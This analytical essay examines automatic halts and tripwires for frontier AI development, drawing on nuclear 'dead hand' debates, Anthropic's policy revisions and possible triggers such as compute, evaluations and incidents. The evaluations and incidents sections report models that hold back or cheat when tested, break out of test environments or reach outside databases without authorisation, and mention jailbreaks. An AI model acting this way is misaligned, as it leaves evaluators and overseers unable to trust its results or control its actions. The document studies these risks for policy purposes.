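Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider automating its nuclear response, because they were worried about shrinking warning times. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it. This goes further than Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI was "no panacea" and set out three alternatives: forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first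 on good intelligence, and missiles placed close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that warning times had changed much. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give leaders more time. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He also doubted that software could cope with the information available in a war. An adversary would feed false data to American sensors before the fighting and attack the sensors and communication links once it began. AI had mastered Go, but Go players can always see where all the pieces are. O'Brien also argued that only a person can be held accountable for a decision to kill millions. To reduce the risk of leaders dying or losing contact too soon, the government could instead buy mobile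 command posts or give the president's aircraft the ability to refuel in the air.

Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Official policy has since moved in the opposite direction. Schwartz and Horowitz report that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all committed to limiting the use of AI in nuclear command.

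### Do automated threats persuade people?

No state has ever openly threatened another with an automatic nuclear launch, so Schwartz and Horowitz had no historical cases to study and ran survey experiments in Britain instead. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, the Western military alliance, so Britain is obliged to help defend it. In the story, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

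After answering questions about this version, participants read another in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the threat was real. In the automated case, they also confirmed that the system was switched on.

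The researchers first put this to 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Making the threat explicit, whether Putin or a computer would carry it out, raised the share of participants who thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO defied the warning from 35 to 56 per cent, and cut support for defying it from 54 to 45 per cent. Participants put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Strong opposition to defying the threat was also higher, at 20 per cent for the computer and 10.9 per cent for Putin.

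The wording may have exaggerated the difference, since participants had read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and a real system might well include an override. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, leaving out that sentence and the matching one about Putin. Participants still thought an automated launch more likely. They were also slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

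In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of Parliament. They used the milder wording and showed each MP both threats in random order. The MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use were almost the same for the automated threat (39.1 per cent) and the other (38.5 per cent), but the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
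|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | Lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to a machine. The theory of tied hands predicts that the MPs would find the automated threat more believable, but neither explanation requires that they did. The evidence that automation adds credibility therefore comes from the public and not from the MPs, who are closest to the decision.

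The answers about accidents further weaken the case that automation makes a threat more effective. A threat works by making obedience look safer than defiance. In the 2023 study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO defied Putin, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points if NATO obeyed him. Russia looked more dangerous, but obedience looked no safer by comparison. The MPs' estimates show the same pattern, with defiance adding about 12 points to the risk when Putin would decide (38.5 less 26.3) and about 11 when the computer would (39.1 less 28.2). Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could still help Putin, because a frightened target may back down to end the crisis, as Schelling's second climber does.

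### From threats to halts

A deterrent threat has failed if anyone has to carry it out. Kahn's machine is worth having only if it never goes off, and his president hesitates because retaliation would save nobody. A halt, by contrast, is meant to happen when a test shows that a model is dangerous. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, stopping work prevents harm even if no rival ever heard of the promise to stop. The developer may still be tempted to carry on, but has a reason to follow through that the president lacks.

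Because halts are survivable, developers can also practise them. The Soviet military could test its radio links and fire a single missile at an empty target area, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. A developer could stop a real training run for an hour every month while inspectors watched. Such a drill might have exposed the fault at OpenAI in September 2026, when a run that should have stopped automatically kept going. Repeated drills would give outsiders evidence that the mechanism works, whereas participants in the Estonia experiments had to rely on the intelligence agencies for that assurance.

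The two kinds of commitment also target different parties. Kahn's machine punishes an enemy for what the enemy does, so its owner has good reason to want accurate sensors. (The nearest equivalent in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed balance in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects.) A halt restrains the company that builds the model, and that company usually runs the test as well. It may prefer not to find the danger, and it can avoid doing so by choosing easier tasks, testing less often or stopping the evaluators before they have brought out the model's full ability. Because the company can influence whether the halt is triggered, making the halt automatic is a credible commitment only if someone else runs the test or can check it.

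Kahn's objection about control is much weaker for AI halts, because a mistaken halt does far less harm than a doomsday machine going off by mistake. Suppose that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent without a doomsday machine and zero with one, and that the end of all human life would be ten times as bad as the war. The machine would then do more harm than good if it went off by mistake more than once in a thousand years on average. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, the rigid rule for halts was better than discretion even if almost four alarms in five were false. O'Brien's point about ambiguous data is also weaker for halts, because a doubtful sensor reading can be a good reason to pause a training run while someone investigates, even though it would be a terrible reason to launch missiles.

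Some halts would do far more harm than delay work by a few days. Switching off a model that hospitals depend on could endanger patients, and a long pause could let a less careful rival take the lead. Kahn's objection also applies, in a milder form, if the halt is irreversible.

A halt is less credible if it can be undone. The doomsday machine is convincing partly because nobody can call it off. If a developer's own board can restart a run the next morning, the automatic stop only postpones the temptation to continue by a few hours. A reversible halt can still be credible if the restart has as much protection as the stop, for example by requiring a second test or the agreement of someone outside the company.

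Visibility matters less for an automated halt than for a doomsday machine. A secret doomsday machine can't deter anyone, while a secret halt would still stop a dangerous training run. But it couldn't persuade a rival to slow down or a government to hold off legislation. They would need to know what triggers the halt and that the mechanism is switched on, and publishing the rule shows only the trigger.

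Schelling's use of chance does not carry over to AI halts, which need more certainty than nuclear threats do. Chance works in nuclear threats because nuclear war is so terrible that even a small risk of it is frightening. Kahn, in a passage Wohlstetter quotes, thought that a criminal might respond best to the certainty of a small punishment, but that nations might respond better to a small risk of utter destruction. A halt is closer to the criminal's case. In the worked example, halting after a true alarm brought a gain of 40, so a mechanism that worked only one time in ten would bring an average gain of 4. A rival deciding whether to slow down would discount the promise of a halt just as heavily.

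Automatic systems also need to be switched on. Perimeter could not act until the leaders sent the preliminary command, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that people must design and activate any automatic launch system, so automation reduces human choice without ending it. If a developer has to arm its automatic halt before each training run, it can break its promise by leaving the halt unarmed, well before any alarm. The Soviet leaders had a good reason to keep their system off in peacetime, because a mistake could have started a nuclear war. A developer that loses a few days of training to a false alarm has much less reason to leave its halt off.

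## What happened to the halts AI companies promised?

By the middle of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy under which they might halt work on a dangerous model. Anthropic has since replaced its promise with much narrower ones. In November 2026, its managers chose to delay a model although no tripwire had fired.

### What if-then commitments were for

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt them. His Carnegie Endowment primer uses the example of a model that can help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. In practice, a developer that can't meet these conditions would have to pause development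 when the first warning signs appear.

The two conditions each address a known weakness. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, and anyone who has the weights can remove it altogether.

In this scheme, a developer halts only if its safeguards are not ready in time. A developer that expects a dangerous capability in two years can hire security staff now to have the safeguards ready and avoid stopping work. Karnofsky also thought the commitments could appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. People who expected it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who thought it might never come would be agreeing to little more than the cost of some tests.

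Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. In his view, companies would try out different tests and safeguards and learn which ones were practical, which would make it easier to write rules that regulators could enforce. It would matter less that a company could easily break its promise if a law with real penalties soon replaced it.

In a post explaining the rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But it also reports that government action has been slow and that safety has made little progress at the US federal level.

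### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it described this pledge as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The pledge did not depend on what other developers did.

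The arrangement worked roughly as Karnofsky had hoped at the lower levels. The third level required stronger protection against people who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic built filters to block content that could help them do so, and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. It says the policy pushed its staff to build the safeguards in time.

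The company revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. These are the changes that bear most on a halt.

| Version | Date | Effect on halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards for the next level are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The pledge stays, but a judgement based on all the evidence replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
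| 3.0 | February 2026 | The general pledge goes, and Anthropic promises delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic makes clear that it remains free to pause in any circumstances |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the capability level on which both remaining promises depend |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

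### When Anthropic would still have to halt

The two remaining promises are in an appendix on competitors and concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, defines these as models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are likely to be causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

One promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

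The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a single better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises in the appendix to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

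These conditions reverse the burden of proof. The 2023 pledge required Anthropic to stop unless it had adequate safeguards, whereas the current policy lets it continue unless it has strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies. Neither of the current policy's promises covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards. Amodei has described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that this situation is normal.

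Under the first promise, Anthropic could also end a halt once a competitor caught up, even if the model was still as dangerous as when work on it stopped.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether work goes ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. In some cases, outside reviewers must examine the company's published risk reports. These reviewers can publish criticism but cannot order a halt under the policy.

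Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with risk reports, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals, which it calls "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" rather than hard commitments. It must disclose in the reports when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models pose a similar one. Employees, journalists and legislators now have more information than they had in 2023, which helps with noticing danger, but the company remains free to report a danger and carry on.

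### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because it thought pausing alone might make the world less safe. The introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a scenario in which one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on without them. The developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

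A pause removes the risk from the company's own model. Anthropic's argument depends on the pause also raising the risk from rivals by a larger amount. Suppose a careful developer's next model carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 4 per cent. A pause by the careful developer makes the world less safe only if the loss of its research and example raises the rival's risk to more than about 5 per cent.

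Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have built similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. A company that dropped out of the race might lose this influence on other companies, but it could keep studying its existing models, at least for a while.

The argument for an exception weakens as the careful developer's own model becomes more dangerous. If that model carried a 10 per cent risk, pausing would be worse than continuing only if it raised the rival's risk from 4 per cent to about 14. A tripwire is supposed to trigger a halt when a company's own model is unusually dangerous, which is when the argument for an exception is weakest.

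Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay, gave a version of the argument that leaves out influence. Suppose you think AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if you build it quickly, but only about 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can believe this about itself, and then all of them would race, even if each would rather that everyone slowed down.

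*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier companies, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter now has 1,386 signatures.

Conditional promises make some sense in this position, as they do in the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic hopes they will help avoid a race to the bottom, provided other developers also show clearly what they are doing. But a company can't match its competitors' precautions if it can't see them, and outsiders can't tell when it should be matching them.

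Anthropic gave three further reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Second, governments had not stepped in as the company had hoped. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

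Anthropic says it could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose. Admitting the problem was more honest, but for a competitor or government that had been relying on the pledge, the result was similar to a broken promise. Anthropic reasoned like the developer in the earlier example of time inconsistency, but before it had reached the levels at which the pledge might have become burdensome.

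### Was the pledge ever binding?

After the rewrite, critics accused Anthropic's staff of having described the policy as binding when it was not. Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitments were firmer.

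Karnofsky is right about the text, but his reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because people may have acted on the impression. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited from thousands of candidates, many of whom came because the company was known for some responsible practice. If the pledge to pause was one of those practices, it helped the company gain staff in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 those people could not undo their decision to join.

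The episode also gives a rough idea of the penalty for withdrawing such a promise. Anthropic needed its board's approval and faced public criticism. In Patell and Guest's terms, that penalty was smaller than what the company thought it would lose by keeping the pledge. A company can reduce the penalty further by amending the promise before an alarm goes off, because then it doesn't visibly break its word on any particular day.

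### Thresholds that move

A company can also keep a promise to halt while changing its view of what would trigger the halt. Anthropic's changelog contains several examples, each with a reason.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a threshold for models able to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching it would have automatically triggered higher safety standards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to further testing and faster preparation. It had decided that these abilities did not require the stricter safeguards at the levels it first had in mind.

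In May 2025, the same month it activated its third-level safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees could steal a model.

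The threshold for automating AI research has moved most often. According to Anthropic's (2026) update log, the company determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with one that a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

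This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI's abilities grow, so in April Anthropic specified the second, which is harder to reach. In the company's example, if more compute and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 each year. Under the July version, the threshold would not be crossed if AI research tools only kept progress at its old rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

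The appendix on competitors uses this threshold to define highly capable models. Anthropic therefore revised the trigger for its two remaining promises twice in less than five months, while the company was close to the kind of automation the trigger describes.

Some critics argue from changes like these that a capability that sounds alarming in theory seems ordinary once a model has it and nothing terrible has happened. The company then reinterprets the threshold, they say, and the next model starts from a higher baseline. The proposed remedy is a retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers would ask what they would have promised several years ago if someone had described today's models to them, and would take those precautions now.

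Such a commitment would be hard to enforce, because nobody wrote it down and people would disagree about what it contained. It would also preserve old mistakes. Someone in 2020 might have promised to stop at the first model that could hold a convincing conversation, and few people would now defend that threshold. Anthropic says it has learned more about the risks, and that may correctly explain every change in its log.

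A company learning from experience and a company giving in to temptation would write very similar changelogs. Amador and colleagues' case for flexibility rests on knowledge that others can't check, but the reasons for redefining a threshold are mostly technical arguments that an outsider could check. Anthropic could let an independent body decide whether to accept a new definition, or it could apply the definition only to later models. Either option would barely limit its ability to learn.

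### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

OpenAI's early framework had the simplest halt clauses. It sorted capabilities into four levels, from low to critical, and scored each model after taking safeguards into account. The company could deploy only models that scored medium or below and continue developing only those that scored high or below, so a critical score meant development had to stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework kept this commitment.

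Google DeepMind kept more discretion. Under the 2024 version of its framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". More precise testing could count as such a protocol. The framework did not specify which safeguards each dangerous capability required, so the company would decide case by case.

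| Developer | Early promise | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Pause if safeguards for the next level are not ready | Revision by the board, including when rivals make no similar promise |
| OpenAI (as of 2024) | No further development of a model that scores critical after safeguards | Leadership's judgement of the score |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Hold deployment or development, or add other protocols | The company's choice between the two |

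OpenAI and Google DeepMind also later made their commitments depend partly on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision, the company's adoption of the framework's measures depends partly on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause is more demanding because it requires a public announcement before the company relaxes anything. It also applies only after a competitor has acted, whereas Anthropic's current policy uses competitors' lack of safeguards as a reason to promise less in advance.

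A December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' frameworks suggests that vague halt clauses are normal. Graders scored how the companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. No company scored above 50 per cent on putting development on hold, and one of the most common gaps was the failure to specify which capabilities would cause a pause.

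These scores measure what companies have written down, which may not predict whether they would halt. But a competitor or a government deciding whether to rely on a promise has to start from the text, and most of these texts do not make clear when to expect a halt. The grading also took place before Anthropic removed its general pledge.

### Halts by decision in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI restricted its internal use of frontier models. This restriction followed an incident, whereas the framework graded in the 2025 comparison tied a halt to a model's capability level. OpenAI's 30-minute rule dates from August, so it can't explain the first response to the break-in. Managers therefore seem to have made the decision under pressure, which fits Adler's description of that summer's pauses as ad hoc.

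Discretion had an advantage here because managers could respond to what had happened. A tripwire based on test scores might not have fired after a break-in, since nobody had written a condition to cover it. But the managers acted after the damage was done, and an outsider could not have predicted in June what they would do.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because nothing had gone wrong. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and he denied that an incident, or credible concern about one, was the reason. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) mentions rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts dismissed as probably overblown.

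Besides changing a date, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models.

The appendix on competitors did not obviously require any of this. Rivals were only months behind, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that it was far ahead. The delay falls under the freedom to pause that the company spelled out in April, so it is a clear case of free judgement, the first step on the scale from discretion to automatic halts. It is also some evidence against the worry that a company with discretion will never stop, because Anthropic delayed voluntarily and alone, in a close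 race and within weeks of selling its shares to the public.

How much the delay achieved is less clear. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can go on improving algorithms and existing models during the six weeks, so most of the progress still happens. Even the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try before using a new AI model for AI research would do more in the same forecasting model, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

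A halt can protect people by postponing a danger or by giving a developer time to prepare for it. The estimate measures only the postponement, but delaying one training run mostly gives the developer time to prepare. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could be worthwhile even if the dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule.

Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks very low risk would require many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei's strategy behind the delay is for Anthropic to set an example from the front of the race so that others copy its precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that being at the front also leads others to race towards superintelligence,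 and that Anthropic's precautions are too weak to make up for this.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic gave up anything. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might simply have finished pre-training one group of models and be using its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause on this scale. That is a reasonable argument that Anthropic didn't lie outright, but employees would have less to expose if the pause coincided with a gap in the schedule.

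Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. This suggests that investors did not see the halt as a serious loss, but one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and they may have been responding to something else in the essay. Even if the halt did raise Anthropic's value, that is little evidence of whether the company would accept a halt that lowered it.

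The restart also depends on the company's judgement. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

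## What could a tripwire measure, and how often would it be wrong?

Anthropic kept rewriting its thresholds partly because it struggled to measure what they described. Nobody can directly observe how dangerous a model is, so a tripwire has to use something measurable that tends to accompany danger. The main candidates are training compute, capability evaluation results, incidents, and the speed of AI progress.

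| Trigger | Who measures it | When the result arrives | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer or the data centre | Before or during training | Misses efficient models and stops large harmless ones |
| Capability evaluations | The developer's testers, sometimes with outsiders | Days to months after testing starts | Misses abilities that testers fail to bring out and flags models that are only good at tests |
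| Incidents | The developer, its employees or the victims | After something has gone wrong | Misses dangers that have not yet caused visible trouble |
| Speed of progress | The developer and research groups | Months or years after a change | Confuses one unusual model with a trend |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To estimate it, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by how long they run and by the share of their capacity that the run uses. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40 per cent of that. A cluster of 100,000 chips then reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The developer can work this out before the run starts, so a compute tripwire can fire before a dangerous model exists.

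Two laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Crossing either compute threshold brings extra duties but does not stop any work, though a law could use the same threshold to trigger a halt.

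A halt triggered at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed much of the progress of 2026. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

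Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold misses more models over time. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) foresaw this problem when California passed its law. It noted that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than American ones. California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether to change the definition that sets the threshold, so the threshold still depends on human judgement.

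Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would catch more of the efficient models but also cause more false alarms. For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is far weaker than current models, but by outside estimates its training used about twice that much compute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so a lower loss means a better model. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms.

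Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. Companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons of loss between companies are rough. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

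### Capability evaluations

An evaluation measures danger more directly than a compute limit does, because it tests what the model can do. Some supporters of a conditional pause prefer evaluations for this reason. People who disagree about AI in general can often agree not to build a system that tests show to be very dangerous, and a later halt gives safety researchers more capable models to study. But an evaluation needs a model to test, and a developer can influence more parts of it.

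A model's test results depend partly on how much effort the testers make. They can give the model better tools, clearer instructions, more time or more attempts, or train it further so that it stops refusing. A model that completes a task on 20 per cent of its attempts will complete it at least once in ten attempts about 89 per cent of the time. Two laboratories could therefore report opposite results for the same model if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten. A low score shows only that these testers, with this much effort, did not get the model to do the task.

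A test also becomes less useful once every new model passes it, because it can no longer distinguish a slightly worrying model from a very worrying one. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. By November 2026, abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

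Bengio and colleagues found that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests. A model that holds back when it recognises a test produces a missed alarm, while one that cheats its way to a high score can produce a false alarm. One defence is to have AI review the model's written reasoning, as METR did when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The review suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Such reviews work only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

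METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which shows how much outside testers depend on the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's finding on the risk from automated AI research likewise rested substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests. An outsider therefore cannot simply repeat the measurement to check whether such a tripwire should have fired.

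### Acting before the threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third-level safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for them, but the model had improved enough on Anthropic's tests that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

A strict trigger would not have fired, because it required the model to have the capability, and nobody had shown that it did. People using their judgement acted sooner. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's choice of safeguards for that later model, but thought the process behind the choice was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for the next generation.

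The precaution also caused relatively little disruption. Anthropic had already built the safeguards, and it released the model on schedule. If the only option had been to stop work for months, its managers might have responded to the same uncertain result by asking for more tests. The case is therefore good evidence that people can act on suspicion, but weaker evidence that they will do so when it means halting development.

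A rule could copy part of this judgement by reversing the burden of proof, so that work stops unless the developer can rule the danger out. Such a trigger would have fired for Opus 4. It would also fire more often as tests become less able to rule out danger, and someone would still have to decide what evidence is enough.

### Incidents

A tripwire could respond to incidents, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, a theft of weights or an attack that a model helped to carry out. This requires no forecast of what the model might do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's law, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

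California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. These deadlines suit a regulator gathering evidence, but they are slow for a tripwire. In 15 days, the cluster of 100,000 chips described above could complete about half of a run of 10²⁶ operations. A company's own monitors can react in minutes, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires, but then the company that has to stop is also the one responsible for detecting the problem.

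When an incident trigger gives a false alarm, the event really happened, but the cause may be a badly configured server or a careless employee, in which case stopping the model achieves little. Missed alarms are the bigger problem. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might cause no incident until somebody used it to make one. Counting near misses as incidents gives earlier warnings but many more trivial ones. A trigger that counted only catastrophes would give few false alarms, but it would go off far too late.

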